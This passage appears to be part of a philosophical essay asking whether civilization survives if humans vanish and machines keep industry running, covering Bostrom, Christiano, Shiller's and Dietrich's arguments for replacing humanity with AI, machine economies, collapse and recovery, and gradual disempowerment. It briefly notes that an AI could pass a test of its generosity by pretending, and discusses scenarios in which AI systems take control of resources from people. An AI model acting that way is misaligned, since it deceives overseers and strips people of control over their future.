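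A few hundred people could have healthy descendants for centuries, and would also have a shared language, marriages, feuds and stories. With machines running the hospitals and libraries, they might be better educated than any village in history. They could still keep up only a small part of what people do now. Suppose that a practice needs m people at any one time and that a fraction p of the population takes it up. The population must then be at least

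N = m/p

If a tradition of theatre needs 50 actors, writers and directors, and one person in 1,000 is interested, it needs a population of 50,000. A branch of scholarship that needs 200 people and attracts one person in 100,000 needs a population of 20 million. Both examples are invented. People without jobs might also have time for more interests, and if ten times as many took up the theatre, a population of 5,000 would be enough. A language needs far fewer people, because everybody speaks it.

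Early Sumer gives a rough upper limit on the minimum size of a civilization. Childe put the populations of the first Sumerian cities at between 7,000 and 20,000, and nobody doubts that the Sumerians were civilized. A single city wasn't a whole civilization, since it traded with its neighbours and shared their gods and script, but a handful of such cities would have had fewer people than a large modern town.

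Preserving *our* civilization would take more, because it contains thousands of languages and many religions, legal systems and kinds of music. It would also matter who survived. Iceland maintains its own language, literature, parliament and courts with fewer than 400,000 people. If everyone else died, Icelanders could carry on all of that, and whatever they had adopted from elsewhere, but not the life of Lagos or Kyoto. The same number of people chosen at random from the whole world would represent far more traditions but might preserve fewer, since most survivors would have nobody nearby who spoke their language.

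So the number could be in the tens of thousands if any human civilization will do, and in the millions or more if a good part of ours has to survive. Either figure could be well below Stross's lower guess of 100 million for production, which may be why the question has seldom come up. As long as production needs that many people, a society that keeps its factories running will also have enough people to put on plays, hold elections and bury their dead. If production no longer needed people, somebody would have to want them to exist for some other reason.

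## The view that it depends on the machines' minds and values

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks a society could be far richer and more inventive than ours and still be worthless if nobody in it were conscious. Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) quotes the passage from his book *Superintelligence* that compares such a society, which performs economic miracles "with nobody there to benefit", to a Disneyland without children.

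Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing people as such. In an earlier version of the idea, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he writes that whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon seems to make no fundamental moral difference. For him, the catastrophe would be a world without even conscious machines whose welfare matters.

This conditional view implies that everything worth preserving could be lost while every mine and laboratory kept working, which the function view rules out. It also differs from the people view, since it implies that machines of the right kind would be enough. To judge the world in the thought experiment, we would therefore have to know what the machines in the power plants are like, above all whether they experience anything. Bostrom's claim is about value, though, so someone could agree with him and still call the empty society a civilization, though one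 that nobody had reason to preserve.

### How competition could empty a society

Bostrom's route to this society starts with people who upload themselves and make many copies. Engineers then learn to separate a mind into parts and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that once did its own accounts now buys time on an arithmetic module. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to make its decisions. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, and minds gradually become less like ours. Some uploads would rather do everything themselves, but they are less efficient.

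Even a small disadvantage can greatly reduce the hobbyists' share of wealth over time. Suppose the wealth of the outsourcers grows by 10 per cent a year and that of the hobbyists by 9 per cent, and each group starts with half of the total. The hobbyists have 29 per cent after one century and about 1 per cent after five centuries. They are still much richer than when they began, so a shrinking share needn't mean extinction. Bostrom makes this distinction, but he doubts that the hobbyists could stop their competitors from taking what they need.

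Rapid copying makes things worse because an upload can reproduce almost instantly. Without limits on reproduction, the population would grow faster than the economy, and average income would fall until it barely covered the cost of running a mind. An upload that spent 1 per cent of its income on music would then go bankrupt. Each step makes sense for whoever takes it, but eventually there may be no conscious beings left, only systems that resemble companies without any people.

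The process could stop earlier if a language module, for example, works well only with the arithmetic module it developed alongside. Bundles about the size of a human mind might then remain the most efficient, though Bostrom sees no compelling reason to be confident of this. Consciousness might also come with any sufficiently capable intelligence, in which case outsourcing couldn't remove it. Bostrom's second scenario covers this possibility: the workers are conscious but do nothing except drudgery, endlessly improving the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

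Art and play might survive as ways of showing off, as the peacock's tail has, but Bostrom gives several reasons for doubt. Uploads don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind's abilities with less effort than the mind would need to demonstrate them in a poem. Showing off can also be purely wasteful, as when Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

He offers both scenarios to undermine the assumption that evolution will keep producing better forms of life, not as predictions. He argues that if competition did lead this way, only a single power at the top of the world order could prevent it. Slate Star Codex agrees that competition this severe would eliminate love, family and hobbies, but thinks a future under a single power is more likely. The machines in the thought experiment could also have lacked consciousness from the start, if engineers built them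 to run mines and never gave them any experience.

### Four conditions that can come apart

Consciousness is only one proposed condition. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* analyses a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would still make good successors. He distinguished whether an AI's welfare matters from whether the things it wants are good, two questions that are easy to confuse. He thinks the second matters more in the long run, because a powerful AI's preferences would shape everything else. For example, a contented AI could run a trillion suffering workers if it didn't care about them.

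Adding the quality of the machines' lives and their treatment of others gives four conditions:

- the machines are conscious;
- their lives go well;
- they hold values that we could endorse;
- they would treat us as we would treat them.

A machine could have values we endorse without being able to feel anything. Such machines might protect the forests, restore old paintings and carry on research for ten thousand years. We could endorse all their aims, yet nobody would ever enjoy the paintings. On Bostrom's view that world is uninhabited, unless the animals in the forests count, but someone who values beauty or knowledge for its own sake might think it much better than a barren planet.

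Suppose the caretakers are conscious and admirably devoted to their work, but are in pain most of the time because their designers used pain to make them avoid damage. Or suppose they are blissfully happy but want only to turn the galaxy into paperclips, a plan few of us would endorse. Someone who cares only about happiness should prefer the paperclip makers, while someone who cares about what the future contains might prefer the suffering caretakers, or neither.

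The fourth condition requires less than shared values. A machine might keep its promises and spare the weak but have tastes that we found pointless. Christiano defended something like this with a deliberately strange argument. He imagined many civilizations, each of which must either risk extinction by building AI or hand its world to an alien civilization that it has simulated on its computers. If each hands over only to aliens who would do the same in its place, the generous civilizations exchange worlds and the selfish ones get nothing. He admitted that the plan was hopelessly impractical. The argument explains why someone might trust a successor without sharing its tastes, but it works best if the successor arose much as we did. Present AI systems have a very different origin, because companies train them to do useful work. A system clever enough to recognise a test of its generosity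 could also pass by pretending.

Christiano called an AI a good successor if handing it control would be better than a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of a successfully aligned AI. He still preferred aligned AI to a probably good successor, because people could keep thinking about what they wanted before doing anything irreversible. He also warned against comparing AI systems only to children, since they might equally resemble a profit-maximising company that spreads through the universe and could be better than humans at seeming human.

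*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that people expect little value from unaligned AI largely because they picture a paperclip maximiser. Its evidence is a Twitter poll, which may show what people imagine but not what unaligned AI would be like. It is still fair to ask why a system trained on human writing would end up with such alien preferences. The profit-seeking company is harder to dismiss because its goals would be familiar.

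Trying to meet one condition may also make another harder to meet. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say that AI development should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. If a machine is conscious, repeatedly altering its mind until it wants what we want might mistreat it. But if we leave its mind alone, it may never develop values we could endorse.

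### Shiller's argument for replacing ourselves

Years before the successionist symposia in San Francisco and New York, two philosophers argued that suitable machines ought to take our place. The more careful argument is by Derek Shiller, whom Finneron-Burns cites. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in 2017, reasons roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
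2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our worst traits, such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. Artificial creatures could therefore live much better lives than ours, and would make better use of the same land, energy and materials.
4. If a modest sacrifice on our part would make later generations far better off, we should make it, even when it changes who those generations are.
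5. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost to us would be low.

Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and devote our resources to them. He doesn't propose killing anyone or forcing people to stop having children. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether replacement would be a duty, and calls it only "the good and decent thing" to do.

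The fourth premise is the argument's main moral claim. Shiller supports it with a more widely accepted principle, that we shouldn't make ourselves slightly better off by making future generations much worse off. Climate policy shows why this principle can't be about harm to particular people. A different policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it produces a different population. The people who suffer from our emissions would not have existed without them. Shiller argues that if polluting is still wrong, it must be because we chose a future with less well-being over one with more, and that we then have a similar reason to choose a future with more well-being over our own.

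He considers the objection that struggle and imperfection make life worth living. He replies that, if so, we could give the machines the imperfections that do the most good, even gambling problems or bad luck in love. He thinks it very unlikely that evolution has already given us the best possible amount of misery. He responds to the suggestion that we improve humans instead by arguing that our bodies weren't made to be easy to repair and would still need food and space.

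He replies that if the human species is worth keeping for variety, a token number of humans in small communities would do. Here he concedes more than he seems to, because on the people view, small communities might be enough for some human civilization to survive.

Shiller says sceptics could object in three ways. They could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had. They could hold that something about us is irreplaceable. Or they could say that we owe future generations very little, which he considers extreme. He thinks the first objection does not affect the moral question, because better science might one day remove the doubt.

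Until then, though, the doubt is a strong reason to wait. Suppose that a human population is worth 1, and the machines that could replace it are worth 10 if they are conscious and nothing if they aren't. If there is a 20 per cent chance that they are conscious, replacing ourselves now has an expected value of 2, which is better than never doing it. But if we could wait until we knew, and then replace ourselves only if the machines were conscious, the expected value would be

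0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8

Waiting is better as long as we lose little by it and can eventually find out what the machines' minds and values are like. If we can't find out, following the argument would mean risking everyone's future on a guess.

The second kind of resistance doesn't depend on doubts about machines. Frick's claim that we should sustain humanity for its own sake conflicts with the idea that our resources should simply go to whoever would live best. Shiller regards attachment to our species as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race, but Williams's defence of that attachment has already shown that the comparison alone is not enough to establish this.

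### Dietrich's moral version

Dietrich's *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007) relies more on how badly humans behave than on how happy the machines would be. He argues that humans are causing a mass extinction of other species and that they murder, rape and abuse one another. He attributes much of this to our evolved psychology, so he doubts that education can cure it. He concludes that if we could build machines with our good qualities and without our bad ones, we morally should, and then we should leave.

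The inference that our faults are incurable because they evolved is weak. Murder rates differ enormously between countries and centuries, and they change far too quickly for genes to explain, so something other than evolution must affect how often people kill. The last step is also doubtful, because the existence of kinder machines would not by itself make it right for us to disappear, and the machines might help us behave better instead.

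Dietrich spends most of his essay on a different objection, that such machines would have no sense of wonder because they would inherit a finished scientific picture of the world, in which the sun was never a god and thunder was only a shock wave. With nothing to be in awe of, they might look after the planet conscientiously but create neither art nor profound science. He replies that they would still face the old problems of philosophy, such as why anything is conscious, and that the difficulty of these problems would make them wonder. This shows that they would have something to wonder at, but a machine could also recognize that a problem was unsolved without feeling any wonder.

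Both philosophers argue that a successor would be valuable, which is different from arguing that it would continue our civilization. Shiller's argument would work just as well if the new creatures inherited nothing from human culture. Dietrich comes closer to the function view, because he thinks art and science are worth preserving and expects the machines to know Aristotle and Kant. But his reason for replacing us is that the machines would be better than we are, which could also be true of beings with no connection to our civilization.

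### An economy without human customers

The conditional view also raises a problem about the word "production". We usually think of an economy as making things people want. If everyone is dead, it is unclear whose wants the machines' output would serve, or whether it should count as output.

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, avoids the problem by describing humans and machines in the same terms. Economists normally treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest. Anton Korinek, an economist, treats both as entities that use up resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and that supply labour or other services in return. As he puts it in UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, people consume food and machines absorb electricity, "but the basic economic function is the same". His condition for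 supply to equal demand is

Xʰ + Xᵐ = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T)

Xʰ and Xᵐ are what humans and machines consume. The function F gives total output, which depends on human labour Lʰ and machine labour Lᵐ, each multiplied by its productivity A, and on a fixed resource T, such as land or energy. If the humans vanish, Xʰ and Lʰ are both zero, but the equation can still hold with positive output if the machines can produce without human labour. Suppose each machine makes 10 units of power and parts a year. It uses 8 to stay in working order, and the other 2 go into building more machines, so all the output is used. Once the machines become so crowded that each makes only 8 units, maintenance uses all of them.

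In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) estimates how much American output machines already absorb. He counts household consumption as absorbed by humans, investment as absorbed by machines, and government spending as shared. In 2018, the human share was 68 per cent of output, the machine share 18 per cent, and the government share 17 per cent. (The total exceeds 100 per cent because the country imported more than it exported.) He thinks the machines' share is much too low, because the accounts treat most of what machines use as a business expense. But people made nearly all of that investment in order to consume more later, so the figures don't show that machines already have an economy of their own.

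An economy could also stall for lack of customers. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, imagines an island where machines take over all the fishing and coconut picking. The workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The owners each want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts, so total demand is 200 units and there is no reason to produce more. This is compatible with Korinek's account, because his machines use what they make, while the island's machines make only food for people. A machine economy needs continuing demand for its output, which could come from the machines' own upkeep and expansion.

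Korinek and Lockwood (2026) give the machines goals as well. In their model of how to tax very advanced AI, an AI entity owns all the capital and divides its resources between its own projects and further growth. Human beings live on the tax. Capital changes from one year to the next according to

Kₜ₊₁ = (1 − τ)γA × Kₜ

Here τ is the tax rate and A is the amount that each unit of capital grows to in a year. γ measures the AI's patience, and the AI spends a fraction 1 − γ of its resources on its projects. In the basic model, the best tax rate for the humans is 1 − β, where β measures their patience. Suppose A is 1.2, γ is 0.95 and β is 0.96. The AI then spends 5 per cent of its resources on its projects, the tax rate is 4 per cent, and capital grows by about 9.4 per cent a year. If the humans died and nobody collected the tax, capital would grow by 14 per cent a year.

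The model gives the AI no weight in social welfare, so welfare would end with the last human even as growth accelerated. This is a formal version of Bostrom's empty society. Anyone who thinks the AI is conscious and enjoys its projects would have to give it some weight, and the economics can't determine how much.

In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says that the economy needs neither humans nor their demand, and could be "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines", though he doesn't think this is what we want. The word "for" is ambiguous here, because his framework requires only that a machine behave as if it had preferences. Manzotti (2022), in *I Shop Therefore I Am*, similarly argues that AI can reproduce the relevant characteristics of a human consumer. But a machine can use goods without their being produced for its sake, as a furnace uses coal.

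If output means whatever serves human wants, it fell to zero in the thought experiment when everyone died, even though the power plants kept running. This definition doesn't support the remainder view, and neither does the definition of discovery that requires a human to understand it. If output instead means whatever some system uses to pursue its goals, production continues, but whether it benefits anyone depends on whether the machines can be better or worse off.

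### What is known about machine consciousness

No test can yet establish whether a machine is conscious. Shiller sketches the usual argument that one could be. If artificial parts can do what neurons do, we could build something that behaves as we do, for similar internal reasons, and we would be under pressure to accept that it has similar experiences. We reason about animals in much the same way. But language models learned to talk from text in which people described their feelings, so they could produce the same descriptions whether or not they felt anything. What they say about themselves is therefore weak evidence of consciousness unless their internal workings support it.

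In 2025 Anthropic reported experiments in which it artificially activated the internal pattern for a concept in its Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This suggests that a model's reports about its internal states are sometimes accurate, though quite unreliable. It doesn't show that the model experiences those states, since a car's warning light can accurately indicate low oil pressure without the car experiencing anything.

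Another approach is to check whether a machine has the features that matter in a scientific theory of human consciousness. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a limited workspace where many specialised, unconscious processes can all use it. In July 2026 researchers reported a "global workspace" in language models. If the finding holds up, it is evidence that these systems have something like the organisation that the theory associates with consciousness. Someone who accepts the theory, and thinks that such organisation is enough to make a machine conscious, should then become more confident that language models are conscious.

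Other people have less reason to change their minds, because the theory is disputed. In 2025 *Nature* published a test of global workspace theory and a rival, integrated information theory, whose supporters had agreed on the predictions beforehand. Brain recordings from 256 people contradicted some important predictions of both theories. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure and not on the program it runs, so an ordinary computer would have almost none even if its software contained a perfect workspace.

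The finding also concerns only the first of the four conditions. A workspace could make pain available to the rest of a mind as easily as pleasure, and it could serve generous or cruel goals. We also don't know that the machines running the power plants in the thought experiment would be built like today's language models. Their designers might have found a more efficient system that did the same work without a workspace, as Bostrom feared.

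## What the rival definitions say about six possible futures

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or severe and lasting damage to that life's chances of developing well. He fears a world of machines that experience nothing. Machines that ran mines and did research would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth, so they might count as surviving intelligent life. Under his definition, their world would still be a catastrophe, because nothing desirable could come of it.

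Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and he counts any new kinds of moral agents we create as part of humanity. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes him as saying that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and arguments. A machine would therefore count if it could examine the world and decide to do what was best, but not if it pursued a fixed target, however clever it was. Feelings aren't part of Ord's test, so the unconscious caretakers who protect the forests and restore old paintings might pass it, if a being that feels nothing can respond to moral reasons.

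Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explicitly includes the capacity to feel in her definition. Her best definition in terms of extinction is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She thinks humans are special because of their intelligence and their high capacity for well-being, so from an impartial point of view it need not be a catastrophe if something else with both qualities replaced them. She also allows that human extinction might not be a catastrophe if an AI that felt nothing took over and then created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

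All three definitions also require some connection to us, although Bostrom's wording doesn't quite capture it. He says that if another intelligent species evolved on Earth after we had gone, its fate would not strictly be part of humanity's future. But his wording would include that species, because it would be intelligent life from Earth. Convergence Analysis therefore prefers to speak of humanity or its "descendants". Greaves similarly thinks that our extinction would be no less of a catastrophe if aliens were thriving elsewhere. Defenders of the function view had to add a historical link to rule out explorers who happened to learn from our books.

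In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill defines collapse as a civilization's loss of "the ability to create most industrial and post-industrial technology". In the thought experiment, this ability still exists, but no human has it. MacAskill treats collapse as short of extinction, so he presumably wasn't thinking of an Earth without humans. Elsewhere, he and Greaves use "human" to include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, so he could count some machines as survivors.

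In a 2019 paper on the long-term trajectories of human civilization, Seth Baum and colleagues sort futures into four paths. Civilization may stay much as it is, suffer a catastrophe, be transformed by radical new technology, or spread into space. Someone who holds the people view would count a world of machines as a catastrophe, while someone who holds the function view could count it as a technological transformation.

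Bostrom, Ord and Greaves would therefore all accept some machine successors and reject others, which puts them closest to the conditional view. But they are trying to identify what is worth protecting, and none of them defines civilization.

### Six futures

The table gives the verdict of each view on whether civilization survives or, in the last column, whether what matters about it does.

| Future | Function view | People view | Conditional view |
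|---|---|---|---|
| A million humans with full technology | Yes | Yes, with much less variety | Yes |
| Humans alive, industry lost | Mostly no, perhaps temporarily | Some civilization perhaps, but little of ours | Partly, and the rest may return |
| Humans alive, provided for, without any role | Yes | Depends on what they still do and decide together | Yes, if their lives go well |
| Humans gone, conscious machines continuing | Yes | No | Yes, if their lives or values are also good enough |
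| Humans gone, unconscious machines continuing | Yes | No | No, for those who require consciousness |
| Uploaded humans only | Yes, if they keep production and discovery going | Disputed | Yes, if they are conscious and live well |

The future with a million humans and full technology is the only one where all three views lead to the same conclusion, that civilization is preserved. A million is a hundredth of Stross's lower guess, so machines would have to do nearly all the work, but production and discovery would continue and people would still be living their civilization. The conditional view leads to the same conclusion because its conditions are meant for machines, and nobody doubts that humans are conscious.

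This future could still be a catastrophe, even if civilization survives in it. If the population fell from eight billion to a million and never recovered, each later century would have about 99.99 per cent fewer people than it would at today's population. Greaves wants a definition of existential catastrophe to cover permanent losses of this kind as well as extinction.

### Losing industry and getting it back

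People can live without industry, since they did for nearly all of their history. Luisa Rodriguez, in research for the Forethought Foundation, asked whether they could do it again if they lost industry suddenly. She defines civilizational collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems failing together for more than six months. These systems include industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government.

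Rodriguez thinks humanity would probably survive even a disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of people, wrecked much of the infrastructure and temporarily changed the climate. The 800,000 survivors could live on leftover food while they learned to farm and fish. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

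One of her main reasons is that the survivors would be scattered. If there are n separate groups, each with a chance q of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

qⁿ

Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in eight groups of a million, and each group had the same 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all would be 92 per cent. Rodriguez acknowledges that the formula underestimates the danger when one event, such as a worldwide plague, threatens many groups at once.

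The survivors would also need the right skills. More than a hundred members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. But Rodriguez points out that between one and two billion people today are probably subsistence farmers, and many of them would know how to feed themselves.

In an unfinished draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez considers whether the survivors' descendants would ever rebuild industry. Farming began separately in several places after the last ice age, so she thinks people would reinvent it if the climate allowed. Industrialisation is harder to judge because it has happened only once. China under the Song dynasty had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery centuries before Britain's industrial revolution, but its growth stalled. Historians disagree about whether China was unlucky or lacked something rare that Britain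 later had.

Rodriguez's best guess is that the conditions for industry would take 10,000 years to arise if history started again. People rebuilding industry would have fewer easily reached natural resources, but they would have books to read, scrap to reuse and engines to take apart. She estimates that recovery would therefore be 3 to 90 times as fast and take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions.

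She then asks how likely it is that a natural disaster would kill everyone first. From how long our genus has already lasted, she puts the chance of this at 1 in 870,000 each year. The chance of surviving for the T years that recovery takes is then about

e^(−T/870,000)

This is 99.99 per cent for a recovery that takes 100 years and 99 per cent for one that takes 10,000 years. Rodriguez puts the odds of recovery at 97 to 99.99 per cent, although her longest estimate, 33,000 years, works out at about 96 per cent.

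These odds are high because even 33,000 years is short compared with 870,000. But the calculation assumes that people will rebuild industry if they survive long enough, so it leaves out the possibility that they survive but never rebuild. Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably substantially wrong. She now thinks lasting stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote it, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder for a very long time.

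If she is even roughly right, the loss of industry is more like an interruption than an end. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates repeated collapse and recovery in ten imagined futures over 1,000 years. For each, it calculates a duty cycle, the fraction of a civilization's lifespan in which it is technologically active. If industry ran for 300 years and then took 100 years to recover, the duty cycle would be 75 per cent, but it would fall to 7.5 per cent if recovery took 3,700 years.

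People would survive throughout, but whether they still had a civilization would depend on how much they had lost. Sumer was a civilization without industry, so survivors living in towns with farms, laws and writing could be civilized too, even if they had little in common with us. If they lived only by hunting and gathering, they would have no civilization in Childe's sense.

A temporary loss also wouldn't be an existential catastrophe under the definitions that Greaves considers, which require the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. If the chance of recovery is 97 per cent and the recovered world is as good as ours would have been, the expected loss is about 3 per cent of that value, plus the value lost through the deaths and the delay. People living through a collapse couldn't know whether it was permanent, so if the definition depends on what actually happens later,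 they couldn't know whether it was an existential catastrophe.

### People with no work and no decisions to make

Moravec imagined humans living on an Earth kept as a nature preserve while machines did everything else. On the function view, civilization would survive there whether or not the humans stayed. On the people view, its survival would depend on how the humans spent their time. Pensioners have no jobs, but they vote, quarrel, sing in choirs and help to bring up their grandchildren. A whole population living this way could keep up its languages, laws and theatre.

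The answer is less clear if people no longer decided anything. KunYuan, the founder of a small AI research company in Singapore, describes a future in which people still sign and approve everything, but AI systems have already defined the problem, selected the evidence and ranked the options. KunYuan calls the end of this process "subjecthood death" and argues that AI could end the human future this way without killing anyone.

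KunYuan's essay doesn't measure how far this has gone, and people have always relied on newspapers, advisers and civil servants for some of their thinking. But if nobody could explain why their country had a particular law, or get it changed, someone who holds the people view could reasonably deny that they were still living their own civilization. On the conditional view, what matters could survive as long as their lives went well, though some would say a life without real decisions can't go very well.

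### Whether people nobody needs would disappear

Being provided for might not last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests partly because they couldn't work without people. We influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and without trying because businesses need workers and governments need taxpayers. The economy of the United States is mostly people making things for other people, since consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending and labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century.

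If machines did the work, most people would lose their wages and much of their influence over what the economy produced. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a say. All of this could happen without machines seizing power, because companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to companies that didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable and may grow richer, but they control less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs, although the economy is enormously wealthy.

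The relative kind could lead to the absolute kind. Suppose people's income grows by 2 per cent a year and the whole economy by 10 per cent. After 50 years, people have 2.7 times as much income, but the economy is 117 times as large, so their share of it is about a forty-fourth of what it was. If prices in general stayed the same, they would be much better off. But if the prices of land and energy rose as fast as the economy grew, people could buy only a forty-fourth as much of either. Those who already owned their land could stay on it as long as the law still protected them.

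People would not necessarily disappear if nobody needed their work. People already look after others who don't work, such as a retired miner who may live for thirty years after his last shift, or a severely disabled child who may never be able to work. People would disappear only if something else also happened, such as the loss of their food, land or wish to have children.

The example is less reassuring if nobody works. Children and pensioners can rely on working adults, who love them, expect to grow old themselves and have considerable power. Without work, no group of humans would have the power that comes from being needed. People would depend on their property, their legal rights, and whether the machines or the machines' owners wanted them around. Korinek and Lockwood's model, in which people live on a tax on the AI's capital, assumes that some government still collects that tax for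 them.

So "not needed" implies "not present" only if whoever controls the resources doesn't want to support people and people can't make them do so. These conditions depend on values and power, and showing that machines can do all the work doesn't establish them.

Kulveit and colleagues support their worry with history. Societies have confiscated property, revoked rights and committed genocide even while they relied on people. They think that, because of this reliance, a society that failed to meet basic human needs would at least eventually collapse, and that automation could remove even this limit. The argument is partly convincing, but being needed has often protected people poorly. Slave owners needed their slaves, which gave them a reason to keep the slaves alive but not to treat them well.

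Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios society slides towards catastrophe, with each change adding to the danger and nothing counteracting it. Jedlička thinks history makes this unlikely, because people respond to what they expect a technology to do. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. In the same way, the expectation of very advanced AI could cause what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", a sudden break in society, before the AI arrived.

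He also borrows an image from Roland's history of military technology, in which inventors open a door and people decide whether to go through it. Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that the people who profit from going through would gain more and more power over everyone else's decision. They discuss whether people would notice what was happening and stop it, and argue that companies could use their new wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

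Jedlička's objection is most convincing for the period when people are still needed, because a strike works only if others depend on the strikers' labour. Opposition that began early enough might win people land, votes or a share of AI profits, which they could perhaps keep after their labour had lost its value. If it began later, they would have much less to bargain with. Jedlička claims only that the future could branch or reverse in ways the gradual scenarios leave out, not that opposition would succeed.

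No society has ever stopped needing people, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, so there is no direct evidence about what would happen if one did. Both sides are extrapolating from societies that needed people.

### Machines and uploads after humans have gone

On the function view, civilization survives whether or not the machines are conscious, and on the people view it survives in neither case. Consciousness matters only on the conditional view, and people who hold that view might require more than consciousness. Without a test for consciousness, they might be unable to tell whether civilization had survived, even if they knew every fact about the mines and power plants.

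A world containing only uploaded humans raises a practical problem for the function view. The uploads would have to run a self-sustaining technology that powered and repaired their computers, or their civilization would end when the hardware failed.

On the people view, the answer depends on whether uploads are human beings. Finneron-Burns and Panickssery might disagree about that even if they agreed about everything the uploads felt and remembered. People who hold the conditional view would care much more about whether the uploads felt anything. If the uploads felt nothing, everyone might have uploaded in the hope of living longer and left behind a world of unconscious machines.

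### Which disagreements Torres's categories explain

Émile Torres divides views on extinction into equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views. This division explains some of the disagreements in the table. It rests on a distinction between the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct.

On equivalence views, how bad human extinction would be depends only on how it happened. If everyone died in the same way, it would be equally bad whether the machines that came after us were conscious or not. If everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered, it wouldn't be bad in either case. Torres, who broadly holds this view, still thinks extinction by catastrophe would be unimaginably terrible. Someone who holds an equivalence view could accept any of the table's verdicts about civilization and still think it mattered very little which one was right.

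Further-loss theorists disagree about what would be lost if humans went extinct, and their answers roughly match the table's columns. If the loss is that nobody finishes our scientific theory of the universe, machines could prevent it by finishing the work, whether or not they felt anything. If the loss is the happiness of future people, only machines capable of happiness could make up for it. That loss could be enormous, since Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people might still be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years with a constant population and lives of 100 years. If the loss is singing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes, which Scheffler includes among the things that would vanish with us, then perhaps these could continue only among humans or beings very like them.

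Pro-extinctionists might reverse the conditional view's ranking of the two machine worlds. The philosopher David Benatar argues that not existing spares people the pains of life without depriving anyone of its pleasures. If the same is true of machines, a world of unconscious machines would be better than one whose machines could suffer. Most pro-extinctionists would still condemn killing people to bring about either world.

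Torres's division can't explain disagreements about the futures in which humans survive without industry or without a role, because humans don't go extinct in those futures. It also doesn't settle whether uploads are human. If everyone uploaded, two people who both wanted to prevent human extinction might disagree about whether it had happened.
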